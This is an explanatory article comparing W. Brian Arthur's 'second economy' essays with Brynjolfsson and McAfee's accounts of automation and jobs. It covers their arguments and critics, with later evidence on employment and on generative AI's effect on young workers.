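# W. Brian Arthur's "second economy" and Brynjolfsson and McAfee's account of automation

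## The two accounts and how they came to be read together

In *The second economy*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2011) introduced the term "second economy" for the digital business processes that run alongside the physical economy and trigger one another with little human involvement. He argued that these processes would generate the coming century's prosperity but not necessarily its jobs. In the same month, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study digital business at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published Race Against the Machine, a short book on why fast technical progress can leave many workers worse off. They expanded their argument in The Second Machine Age in 2014, and Arthur (2017) revised his in *Where is technology taking the economy?*. Both accounts describe a society that grows richer from digital technology while many of its jobs disappear, and journalists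 were using them together by 2013.

In 2011, Arthur was a visiting researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center and an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute. He was a pioneer of complexity science and had been an economics professor at Stanford University. Brynjolfsson was a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management and directed its Center for Digital Business. McAfee was a principal research scientist at the center and its associate director.

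The first two texts came out within days of each other. Arthur wrote his essay for McKinsey Quarterly, the consulting firm's business journal, and the blog Conversable Economist (2011) quoted it at length on 14 October. Digital Frontier Press released Race Against the Machine on 17 October, according to New York Journal of Books' *Race Against the Machine* review. The essay reached a wider public in December, when the Santa Fe New Mexican reprinted it, as the Santa Fe Institute's *Digitization creating a 'vast, automatic, invisible' second economy* (2011) records.

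### Arthur's essay of 2011

Arthur begins with airport check-in. Around 1990 a passenger handed paper tickets to a clerk, who registered the passenger on a computer and took the bags. By 2011 the passenger put a card into a machine and had a boarding pass three or four seconds later. Meanwhile, computers check the flight, the passenger's travel history, seat choice and lounge access, and run the name past US security agencies. They exchange data with passport control at the destination and begin adjusting the seating to balance the aircraft's weight. His other example is freight passing through Rotterdam. People with clipboards used to register arrivals, check manifests and telephone ahead to the next stop. Now the freight passes through a portal that reads radio tags, and servers dispatch it, inform the shipper and the depots along the route, and reroute it if that helps.

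In both cases something happens in the physical economy, a network of machines registers it and works out a response, and the response comes back as a physical action. The second economy is all such processes taken together. Arthur calls it autonomous, meaning that people may design it but don't directly run it. It produces nothing tangible. It won't make up a hotel bed, to use his example, but it tracks inventory, executes trades, bills clients and helps navigate aircraft. He calls what developed "a collective automation", in contrast to the individual robots replacing individual factory workers that people in 1930 might have imagined.

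Arthur makes much of his argument through two comparisons. He compares the second economy to the roots of aspen trees, which share an underground system of about ten miles for every acre of trees, to suggest that the hidden part of the economy may be as large as the visible part or larger. He also says that the Industrial Revolution gave the economy muscles, in the form of machine power, and that networked computers are now giving it a nervous system. He deliberately uses "intelligent" in a narrow sense that doesn't require consciousness. A bacterium that swims toward glucose counts as intelligent because it senses something, changes its internal state and reacts appropriately. On this basis he judges digitization to be the biggest change since the Industrial Revolution, and quite possibly the biggest ever in the economy.

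The numbers behind the claim about size are rough, as Arthur admits. US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, had grown by about 2.5 to 3 percent a year since 1995, and according to studies he considered fairly good, digitization accounted for 65 to 100 percent of that growth. He settles on 2.4 percent a year as the second economy's contribution. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about 30 years, so by 2025 the second economy would be as large as the whole physical economy of 1995. With the lowest figures in both of his ranges (65 percent of 2.5 percent), the doubling would take about 43 years. Much of the extra output he attributes to digital processes is also still flights, freight and bank loans, so the calculation estimates a contribution to one economy and can't show that a separate one exists alongside it.

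Arthur then describes what he calls a downside. Business processes, many of them in services, need fewer people once machines run them, and he thought the resulting job losses already far exceeded the much more publicized loss of jobs to India and China. He takes the term "technological unemployment" from a 1930 essay by John Maynard Keynes, where it means joblessness that arises because machines replace labor faster than new work appears. Arthur concludes that distributing prosperity will be harder than producing it.

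### A recovery with little hiring

Both texts appeared during a recovery in the United States that puzzled observers. The recession that followed the financial crisis had officially ended in June 2009. Between May 2007 and October 2009, unemployment had risen by more than 5.7 percentage points, at that time the largest increase since the Second World War. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) report in *Race Against The Machine*, a research brief summarizing their book, that by 2010 investment in equipment and software had returned to 95 percent of its historical peak, the fastest such recovery in a generation. Layoffs had fallen to their earlier level, but hiring had not picked up. Companies, they write, "brought new machines in, but not new people", and more than two years after the recession officially ended, unemployment was still above 9 percent.

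Brynjolfsson and McAfee list three explanations that analysts were offering. On the cyclical view, nothing new was happening. Demand was weak, the economy was growing too slowly to put people back to work, and hiring would return with growth. On the stagnation view, America's ability to innovate and raise productivity had been declining since long before the recession. The country was short of powerful new ideas, and only faster technical progress would lift it out. The third explanation, the "end of work", is named after a 1995 book by Jeremy Rifkin and blames too much recent technological progress, with computers displacing workers in every sector. They name Keynes, the management theorist Peter Drucker and the economist Wassily Leontief among the many who had made this argument, according to passages from their first chapter in Unearned Wisdom's *Book Summaries*.

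The end-of-work view had a poor record by 2011. US unemployment had been low for most of the period since the 1980s, while computers were spreading through offices, and this did much to discredit the fear. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the technology journalist Farhad Manjoo, who had found that most economists did not take the worry very seriously. The two said they wanted to bring the worry into the mainstream.

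Brynjolfsson and McAfee's own position borrows from each camp. They grant that weak demand is part of the story. They accept the stagnationists' evidence that median income had stopped growing robustly, but where the stagnationists blame slowing innovation, they argue that innovation had sped up so much that it left many people behind. They agree with the end-of-work writers that computerization is bringing deep changes, "but we're not as pessimistic as they are". They argue that some human skills had become more valuable than ever while others had become worthless, and that people with the wrong skills were losing the race against machines. They call this a Great Restructuring, to distinguish it from a Great Recession or a Great Stagnation.

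Arthur is harder to classify. He writes that jobs lost to the second economy are not going to reappear, and he isn't surprised that so much joblessness followed the recession. These views put him near the end-of-work writers, yet he expects the system to adjust. He suggests that a new part of the economy may generate jobs, working weeks may shorten, governments may subsidize job creation, or the idea of a job may itself change, but he doesn't choose among these. Brynjolfsson and McAfee are more definite because they trace the problem to skills and institutions that lag behind technology, which suggests a remedy.

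The explanations can also overlap. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2011), a former IBM executive who reviewed the book on his blog that November, combined two of them. He argued that information technology had raised productivity, so companies could meet existing demand with fewer people and would see no need to hire until demand rose. On that reading, a cyclical slump and technological change together produced the jobless recovery, and the 2011 unemployment figures alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

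### Race Against the Machine and The Second Machine Age

The book that made this case was about sixty pages long and first came out as a Kindle edition, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *How the Digital Revolution is Affecting Employment* noted in the week of its release. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had originally planned a book about the abundance of innovation, called The Digital Frontier, according to a New York Times report that MIT Sloan Management Review quoted. Brynjolfsson gave a similar account to David Rotman for MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013), saying that the two had set out to explain the economic benefits of the new technologies but came to see that the same technologies were reducing the demand for many kinds of worker. They kept the old title as the heading of their conclusion, where they call themselves "hugely optimistic".

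*Race Against the Machine* argues that computers are improving exponentially and have begun to do things that only people could do, so that total wealth grows while some people, perhaps many, end up worse off. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's leading example is driving. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classed driving in traffic as a task that computers could not easily take over. A desert race for driverless vehicles that year, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, seemed to prove them right when the best entry covered less than eight miles of a 150-mile course. Six years later Google announced that its modified cars had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads without any human involvement, and more than 140,000 with minor input from the person at the wheel. In the extract that accompanies WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), Brynjolfsson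 and McAfee conclude that the challenge "has largely been met", which was generous, since a person had assisted the cars for most of those miles.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee explain why such advances arrived so suddenly with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. After 32 squares the total is about 4 billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field. After 64 it is a heap bigger than Mount Everest. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had used the story to show that exponential growth looks unremarkable for a long time and then becomes too large to grasp intuitively. Brynjolfsson and McAfee count from 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis made information technology a category of business investment, and assume that computing power doubles every 18 months. Thirty-two doublings take 48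 years, which puts business computing on the second half of the board from 2006.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee call this a reasonable estimate of something nobody can date precisely, and the caution is warranted. The same calculation gives 1990 with the 12-month doubling that Gordon Moore first observed in 1965, and 2022 with a 24-month doubling. The thirty-third square also has no special significance, since it doubles the one before it just as the second square did. The chessboard explains why people underestimate steady doubling, but it is a weak way to date a break in the labor market.

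The economic half of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's thesis rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity. They quote the definition by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in which many industries use the technology as an input, it has room to improve, and its improvement makes research in those industries more productive. Networked computers fit this definition, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect them to affect virtually every task and job. They also expect a long lag, since companies have to reorganize and workers have to retrain before the gains come through. Because of this lag, they advise people to race with machines by pairing human skills with computers, and society to invest in education and new ways of organizing work.

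*The Second Machine Age* (2014) restates the thesis at book length. The title refers to computers multiplying mental power as steam engines multiplied muscle power in the first machine age. Brynjolfsson and McAfee call the gains from digital technology the bounty, and the growing inequality in who receives them the spread. They argue that the bounty is real even though, according to the summary on publisher W. W. Norton's page for the book, median income had stagnated and employment had fallen in its wake. Norton describes the book as fundamentally optimistic, and it repeats the earlier advice to race with machines.

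### Arthur's essay of 2017

Arthur's second piece for McKinsey Quarterly opens at another airport, Oslo, where he had checked in for a flight without meeting a single person. He still described a second economy, but its main feature was no longer the connections between machines, which he had stressed in 2011, six years earlier. It was now what he called external intelligence, the ability to sense a situation and respond appropriately when that ability is found in algorithms and machines as well as in workers' heads. Businesses can draw on it as if from a library. A Chinese finance company he had visited offered loans through a phone app that combined voice recognition, credit checks and algorithms that weighed the results, and customers received an offer within seconds.

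He places the change in a history of three phases, each lasting about twenty years. Integrated circuits made calculation cheap in the 1970s and 1980s. Networks linked digital processes in the 1990s and 2000s, which is when he now says the second economy began. From about 2010, cheap sensors produced huge quantities of data, and engineers used it to build algorithms that work by association, matching a pattern of pixels to a face or a customer profile to a mortgage decision. Arthur says this ability came as a surprise because people had thought only humans could make associations. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had been struck by the same thing when they wrote about pattern recognition in 2011, and on this point Arthur's 2017 essay is closer to their work than his earlier one was.

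Arthur's conclusion is more political than before. He argues that the economy now produces enough for everyone in principle, but jobs, the usual means of getting a share, are becoming scarcer. He calls the period that follows the distributive era because access to what is produced will matter more than how much is produced.

By 2013 Arthur was describing an "autonomous economy" to Rotman, and in the 2017 essay he mostly writes of the virtual or autonomous economy. *The Autonomous Economy*, a page on his website, lists both essays. The version of the 2011 text quoted there calls the second economy "an autonomous one" at the outset, whereas the original put the word last in a string of five adjectives. The more prominent placement suits his later argument, in which machines supply judgment as well as messages.

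### Citations and pairings

Each side has drawn on the other's work. In chapter 5 of The Second Machine Age, Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Arthur's theory of invention, from The Nature of Technology (2009), to support their view that innovators work by recombining what already exists. In 2017, when economists were assuring the public that new jobs always replace old ones, Arthur replied that horses lost their work for good when motor transport arrived, an observation he credits to Brynjolfsson and McAfee. He used it more pessimistically than they would have, since they had expressly rejected the idea that all human workers would become obsolete.

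Wladawsky-Berger was an early commentator on both accounts. His November 2011 review of Race Against the Machine covers the jobless recovery, the chessboard and the advice to race with machines, but does not mention Arthur. A few weeks later Wladawsky-Berger (2011) devoted a post to the second economy, and he returned to Arthur in 2017. He took the image of a nervous system from Arthur's 2011 essay and wrote that the growing integration of companies and supply chains gives rise to the second economy. In the November review he had already contrasted earlier revolutions, which extended people's physical activities, with a digital one that extends work with information. Arthur draws the same contrast using muscles and nerves, but the review introduced readers only to the book and did not compare the two accounts.

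Rotman combined the two accounts in a June 2013 article for MIT Technology Review. He takes the aggregate claim from Brynjolfsson and McAfee, particularly from a chart that Brynjolfsson liked to show. In the chart, US productivity and employment rise together for decades after the Second World War. From 2000 productivity keeps climbing while employment falters, and by 2011 there is a clear gap, which the pair call the great decoupling. Rotman draws on Arthur to explain how office work disappears. After discussing factory robots, he turns to the automation of clerical and professional routines, which he considers less dramatic but potentially far larger in its effect on employment, and introduces Arthur's digital processes "talking to other digital processes". Arthur told him that these processes were the main reason productivity had grown without a significant increase in human labor.

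So Rotman's article uses Arthur's account to provide a cause for the gap in the chart. The pairing is useful, but Rotman doesn't examine where the two accounts differ or whether one could be true without the other, as it easily could. Several labor economists he interviewed doubted that technology explained the gap. If they were right, Arthur's processes might still have been eliminating back-office jobs while total employment fell for other reasons.

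## How each account explains the loss of jobs

Arthur explains job losses by tracing where a piece of work went. Brynjolfsson and McAfee start from national statistics showing that employment stopped keeping up with productivity, and look for a cause. Arthur's examples show clearly how a job disappears, but not whether new work makes up for the loss. Most of the dispute about both accounts concerns that question.

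### Where the work goes

In 1990, airline clerks handled both information and luggage, and computers took over only the information. Arthur noted in 2011 that someone still had to put the luggage on the belt. By the time he traveled through Oslo, passengers handled their own luggage. One kiosk issued his boarding pass, another printed his luggage tag, and a screen showed him how to attach the tag and where to leave the bag. The airline had eliminated the clerk's job by automating part of it and giving the rest to passengers, but Arthur doesn't distinguish between the two.

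In Arthur's Rotterdam example, the people with clipboards only kept records and sent notifications, so servers could take over all their work. Trucks still have to carry the freight through the portal that reads its radio tags. His examples of shrinking occupations fit the same pattern: paralegals, draftsmen, telephone operators, typists and bookkeepers. In 2011 he exempted police, teachers and doctors because their work needs human judgment and interaction. He narrowed the exemption in 2017, citing radiologists as skilled workers whom algorithms were replacing.

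MIT Technology Review also used the example of airline check-in, in its introduction to *When Machines Do Your Job* (2012), an interview with McAfee. McAfee defined automation as "one fewer job than there used to be, with the same amount of output". He gave the less obvious example of searching through documents before a trial, where by one estimate one lawyer had become as productive as 500. He said a firm might not dismiss 500 lawyers, but the next time it needed the work done, it might hire a few people and use software. On this view, technology can reduce employment without layoffs.

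Arthur ranks the second economy far above offshoring as a source of job losses and calls it the primary cause of all the downsizing since the mid-1990s. He offers no count of jobs for either claim. Both are harder to test if, as he argues in his 2017 essay, connected computers also made offshoring possible by letting a Seattle architecture firm have its detailed drawings done in Budapest or an American retailer monitor factories in China. The same lost job could then be attributed to both the second economy and offshoring. Brynjolfsson later cited an estimate by the MIT economist David Autor and two colleagues that Chinese competition explains about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment. Automation could therefore be a larger cause, but the estimate covers only manufacturing, and Arthur was writing mainly about services.

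### What the arithmetic can show

Arthur supports his examples with a calculation. If productivity rises by 2.4 percent in a year, either the same number of people produce 2.4 percent more, or about 2.4 percent fewer people produce the same amount. He says both are happening and concludes that national output requires fewer people.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the calculation. With working hours unchanged, the number of workers an economy needs is its output divided by output per worker. Ten years of 2.4 percent growth raises output per worker by about 27 percent, so if output stays flat, the economy needs about 21 percent fewer workers. If output also grows by 2.4 percent a year, it needs the same number, and if output grows by 3.4 percent a year, it needs about 10 percent more. The outcome depends on demand and on whether new kinds of work appear, neither of which can be inferred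 from the productivity figure.

When Arthur estimates the size of the second economy, he holds the labor force constant and lets output grow by the full 2.4 percent. Under that assumption, the economy gets richer with no net loss of jobs. He can't count the whole productivity gain both as extra output and as work that no longer needs people.

Kiva Systems' warehouse robots show how demand can change automation's effect on jobs at a single company. A warehouse with the robots could handle up to four times as many orders as one without them, where workers might spend 70 percent of their time walking. Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, nevertheless told Rotman for MIT Technology Review that he doubted the robots had put many people out of work, since some of his customers were growing too quickly to hire enough staff. Mountz had an obvious interest in saying so, but he had also worked at Webvan, an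 online grocer that spent $120 to ship a $100 order and went under. Jobs at a company like that depend on its costs coming down.

### The great decoupling

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's evidence, a chart in which jobs and productivity diverge after 2000, concerns total employment. Brynjolfsson later told Bernstein and Raman (2015), in *The Great Decoupling*, that he and McAfee had examined four measures: output per person, labor productivity, the number of jobs and median household income. All four rose almost in step for more than three decades. Median income began to falter in the 1980s, and by 2015 it was lower, adjusted for inflation, than in 1998. Job growth weakened in the 2000s, even while the economy was expanding. Anyone who attributes both changes to a single technological cause would have to explain why incomes faltered some twenty years before employment did.

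Labor economists mostly objected to the explanation of the chart. Richard Freeman of Harvard told Rotman that it is very hard to separate the effects of technology from those of everything else in an economy, and he doubted that technology could change enough industries fast enough to explain the recent job figures. Autor agreed that something had changed in 2000 but saw little evidence linking it to computers. His own research found that computers had taken over bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production, while jobs grew both in creative and problem-solving work and in services such as cleaning and home health care. Autor therefore accepted much of what Arthur describes about individual tasks, but he denied that it showed what happened to total employment, because "jobs can change a lot without there being huge changes in employment rates".

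Lawrence Mishel reviewed The Second Machine Age in the Economic Policy Institute's *The Robots Are Here and More Are Coming* and called the link between digitization and slow job growth the book's weakest claim. Mishel's explanation uses the same arithmetic as Arthur's. If each worker produces 2 percent more this year than last, the economy can grow by 2 percent without adding a job, so employment rises only when output grows faster than productivity. Output did not grow faster than productivity in the 2000s, which Mishel attributes to the collapse of two asset bubbles and an inadequate policy response. The arithmetic is true whatever the cause, so it can't be used to choose between Mishel and Arthur. Mishel's explanation has the advantage that the bubbles and the recessions after them are well documented, while Brynjolfsson and McAfee infer the effect of technology from its timing.

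Brynjolfsson and McAfee replied to the objection about trade and policy that similar trends had appeared in countries with very different institutions, including Germany, Sweden and Finland. McAfee added a study by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found that labor's share of national income had fallen in 42 of 59 countries, China and Mexico among them. The study is good evidence against a purely American explanation, but it doesn't show that jobs were lost, because a country can pay workers a smaller share of its income while employing just as many of them.

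The productivity half of the chart was harder to defend. Autor doubted that US productivity had grown robustly in the preceding decade, and by 2015 Brynjolfsson agreed that its growth had slowed to its pre-1996 rate by the mid-2000s. If machines had been replacing workers unusually fast, output per hour should have risen unusually fast too. Brynjolfsson answered that official statistics miss free digital services and that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Such a delay is plausible, as there was a similar one with electricity, but it weakens his explanation of the 2000s. Technologies that companies had hardly begun to use productively are unlikely to have already eliminated many jobs.

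### Three routes to technological unemployment

In chapter 11 of The Second Machine Age, Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider three ways technology could cause lasting unemployment, although it had not done so in the previous two centuries.

One explanation is that automation makes a product cheaper, but customers don't buy enough more of it to maintain employment in the industry. Suppose prices fall in line with productivity and each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by only half a percent. Productivity growth of 2.4 percent a year would then reduce the industry's workforce by about 11 percent in ten years. The same doesn't necessarily happen across the whole economy, since customers who spend less on one product can spend the savings on another. Total employment falls only if the other products also need little labor, or if people don't spend the money.

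Technology may also change faster than workers, companies and institutions can adjust. This explanation is closest to the main argument of Race Against the Machine, and it doesn't require work to run out. People who lose one job need time to train for the next, and if new technology makes their new skills obsolete too, unemployment can persist even though each spell is temporary. Katz, a Harvard economist who otherwise expected employment to recover as it had before, told Rotman that workers can take decades to acquire the expertise for new kinds of work.

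Brynjolfsson and McAfee also explain job loss through wages. They point out that the wage at which employers would want to hire everyone again could be too low to live on. A person might then be unemployable in practice, even though a low enough wage would in theory create a job. This is their response to economists, who often reply to fears of automation that wages will fall until everyone is hired.

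### Horses and a virtual country

In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee take up Wassily Leontief's comparison of human workers to horses. It is the most extreme case of the wage argument, because owners don't keep a working horse whose work is worth less than its feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads and the telegraph replaced stagecoaches and the Pony Express. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to about three million by 1960. Brynjolfsson and McAfee put the decline at nearly 88 percent, although their rounded figures give about 86.

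This is also their best answer to Katz, who said that "we never have run out of jobs". American farming employed 41 percent of workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, but people found other work. An observer in 1900 could have used sixty years of growth to make the same argument about horses, and would have been wrong. Katz acknowledged that it was "genuinely a question" whether the historical pattern would hold. But Leontief's warning has been premature before. US unemployment appeared to rise from one business cycle to the next until it passed 10 percent in 1982. The upward trend ended there, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

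Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject the usual reassurance that infinite human wants will keep people employed, because demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century and horses still lost their work. They give two other reasons to expect human work to continue. People want some services from other people, such as coaching, teaching, therapy and live performance. Humans also remained better than machines at many things in 2015, including common sense, handling objects and coming up with useful ideas, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought it unlikely that machines would replace human labor within a decade. They add that people own capital, vote and can revolt, which might let people keep an income without work. They admit that there may eventually not be enough demand for human labor.

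Arthur left out these qualifications when he used the horse example in 2017, and he added offshoring as a second precedent. He wrote that offshoring had eliminated whole industries whose jobs were not replaced, and that the digital economy was now taking jobs away in the same way, but to a virtual country instead of a foreign one.

The image illustrates how a town can lose jobs even if no robot arrives there. It is less convincing as an argument about total employment. Arthur gives no evidence that the country as a whole, and not only the towns that lost factories, failed to replace the offshored jobs. A virtual country also has no workers who earn and spend wages. The money that companies save goes to their owners, or to customers through lower prices. Whether it creates other jobs depends on what these people buy, which is the same question that the arithmetic left open.

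### Employment after 2011

The years since 2011 provide a test. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs is a better measure here than total employment, because it leaves out most students and retirees. That share averaged about 81.5 percent in 2000, 75 percent in 2011 and 80 percent in 2019, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) gives 80.7 percent for November 2026.

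So most of the fall that Arthur, Brynjolfsson and McAfee were trying to explain has reversed, although digital technology kept advancing. The cyclical view fits this best. Arthur may still be right that the jobs at the airline desk never came back, but he was wrong to treat the joblessness of 2011 as a sign that work in general would not come back. Brynjolfsson was more careful. He told Rotman in 2013 that he wasn't ready to conclude that economic progress and employment had separated for good.

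Monthly job counts are easy to misread in this debate, because job losses or low job growth alongside falling unemployment are not by themselves signs of automation. In November 2026 the United States lost 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the drop in unemployment to a workforce that shrank by about 178,000 that month. Berger doubts that the labor force is really shrinking yet, and expects low job growth with falling unemployment into 2027.

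### Young workers and generative AI

Total employment can stay stable while particular groups lose jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to look for such losses since the arrival of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and other content). They reported a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations held steady.

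Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised their study in August, under the same title. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by ratings of how far language models could do or speed up each occupation's tasks, and compare employment with its level in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent.

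The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, much as McAfee had suggested with his example of the lawyers. Young workers already in those occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used the AI model Claude mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they used it mainly to assist their own work. One possible reason firms hired fewer young workers is that language models can reproduce what is in textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but are worse at what people learn on the job.

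The headline figures of 13, 16 and 19 percent overstate how quickly the gap has grown, because the first two adjust for changes affecting whole firms and the latest doesn't. By the latest method, the gap still grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

Whether AI caused the decline is much less clear. Occupations more and less exposed to AI were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The more exposed occupations also employ more graduates. At firms that ADP could track from 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by about 18 percentage points. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap is about 9 points. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically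 distinguishable from zero. They reply that the link with education may itself reflect AI's effect, since formal education teaches the kind of knowledge that AI reproduces. That could be true, but these data can't distinguish such an effect from a weaker job market for graduates with some other cause.

The sample also overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis. They call their results descriptive and decline to say how much of the gap is due to AI.

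Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no sign of this loss of jobs in unemployment. They used a national household survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the increase for 2026 was still not significant. The two studies are compatible if some young people who would once have started in software or customer service are finding work elsewhere. The payroll data suggest that many are. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms was only about 2 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, although it had grown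 in every older age group.

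## Autonomy or productivity as the central change

The payroll study starts from the tasks that AI can do, much as Brynjolfsson and McAfee had asked since 2011 which human skills machines had acquired. Arthur was more interested in what connected machines do together. If software learns to read documents as well as a clerk, someone taking the first approach would ask how much more each clerk can produce, while Arthur would ask what other processes the reading sets off without a clerk. The two approaches also need different evidence, because a process can run without people whether or not it raises output per hour.

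### Response without a controller

In 2011, Arthur modeled his "neural layer" on a primitive jellyfish, which has a net of nerves but no brain. When its chemical sensors detect food nearby, they trigger motor neurons that close the body around the food. In Arthur's comparison, servers are the neurons, and communication links are the axons and synapses between them. Each server can work without information about the whole process. At airport check-in, for example, the computers of the airline, the security agency and the destination each do one part and pass on a result.

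In what Arthur calls collective automation, a network replaces the telephone calls, forms and checks through which many workers coordinated, and no single machine corresponds to a lost job. A factory robot, by contrast, takes one worker's place, so an observer can count the robots and the jobs lost. Arthur thought people could easily underestimate collective automation, and he saw no upper limit to it.

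In 2017, Arthur expanded the network's role to include judgment that sits in machines, which he called "external intelligence". He compared the change to printing, which took information out of monastery manuscripts and let lay readers build on it. Now the ability to use information is moving out of workers' heads, and businesses can combine pieces of this intelligence as they like. He therefore expected companies to "re-architect" whole industries instead of merely replacing staff, and the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page still lists this among the topics of his talks.

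Arthur says such intelligence needs no controller at its center. This describes how the systems run better than it describes who decides their purpose. In the Chinese loan app he admired, several algorithms exchange results without a loan officer. But the app, unlike a jellyfish, has an owner. The lender chooses how much risk to accept and can change that choice.

In 2011 Arthur wrote that in 15 years he would probably cross Los Angeles in a driverless car that exchanged messages with the cars around it. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, has offered rides to the general public there since 2024, although most cars in the city still have drivers. Waymo's cars rely mainly on their own sensors and maps, not on messages from other traffic. Driverless cars arrived because individual machines learned a human skill, which is closer to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's account than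 to Arthur's.

### One skill at a time

Brynjolfsson and McAfee started from Levy and Murnane's spectrum of tasks, which runs from tasks that follow known rules to pattern recognition, where nobody can work out the rules. They argued that computers were moving along this spectrum faster than anyone had expected. Besides Google's car, they cited the translation service GeoFluent as progress in complex communication, and IBM's Watson, which combined communication with pattern recognition and beat human champions on the quiz show Jeopardy!

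Brynjolfsson and McAfee explain the speed with Moore's law. Gordon Moore originally described the number of transistors on the chip cheapest to make per component, and others later extended his observation to disk capacity, display resolution and network bandwidth. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect each doubling on the "second half of the chessboard", where repeated doubling produces very large gains, to increase the number of applications that affect employment.

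However, Moore's law can't be used to predict which skill computers will gain next. Cheap computing made the methods of association that Arthur describes practical, but engineers still needed several years to get them right. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's figures are also loose. They write that computers had become thousands of times more powerful in 30 years, but doubling every 18 months, the rate behind their chessboard date, would make them about a million times more powerful.

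Both accounts underestimated how general the software would become. In 2012 Brynjolfsson and McAfee described computers as lacking creativity and "lost when asked to work even a little outside a predefined domain". Arthur wrote in 2017 that an algorithm that could read lips could not recognize faces. A single language model can now translate a letter, draft a contract and write a program. In *What Makes Us Human* (Arthur and Chen, 2025), a conversation with Long Chen, president of the research institute Luohan Academy, Arthur gave similar examples and ranked generative AI with the printing press. He expected its full effects to take 10 to 40 years to appear.

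### Designers and partners

Arthur calls a process autonomous when people have designed it but are not involved in running it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, by contrast, advise people to race with machines so that they stay involved. They ask entrepreneurs to invent businesses that combine mid-skilled workers with ever-cheaper technology, and schools to teach what computers do badly, such as leadership and teamwork.

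Their best-known example is a 2005 chess tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, in which two amateurs using three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were better at managing their machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. The example therefore supports the advice only for a time, and workers can't tell from the advice how long a particular partnership will last.

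The same software can also serve either purpose, as the payroll study's contrast between automating and assisting uses of Claude suggests. AI agents make the two purposes harder to distinguish. An agent is a language model that receives a goal and some tools and works through many steps without approval at each one. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. While an agent works, it fits Arthur's definition of autonomous. Someone still sets the task and usually checks the result, but neither account covers this supervisory role in much detail.

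Arthur has become less sure that people will remain the designers. In a conversation with Chen, he says he hopes to see an AI that would design a 50-story building and direct the machines that construct it. But he worries that technology has become a "player" in its own right, and he doubts that people will be as satisfied if machines do the creating and planning. His forecasts have also moved away from the jellyfish, toward what sound like systems with a controller. He still admires self-organizing ant colonies, but he now expects AI to set a whole city's traffic lights from camera data and to replace air traffic control.

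### Recombinant innovation and Gordon's forecast

Arthur and Brynjolfsson and McAfee agree most closely about where new technology comes from. They also all disagree with Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who studies long-run growth. Gordon argues that growth was close to zero for centuries before 1750 and that a few great inventions then drove it. The most productive ones appeared between 1870 and 1900: electricity, the internal combustion engine, and indoor plumbing with running water. Each invention yields large gains as people improve and spread it, and then the gains taper off. Gordon thinks computers reached that stage in the 1990s.

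*The Innovation Dilemma*, an extract adapted from *The Second Machine Age* and published by Talking Points Memo, gives Brynjolfsson and McAfee's reply to Gordon. They call his view "innovation-as-fruit", after the economist Tyler Cowen's image of low-hanging fruit that people have already picked. They instead see innovations as building blocks, a view they say they share with Arthur and the economist Paul Romer. On this view, inventors mostly combine things that already exist, and each combination can be used in later ones. Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize for a method of copying DNA in which, by his own account, every step had been done before. Facebook built on the web, and Instagram built on photo sharing and digital filters.

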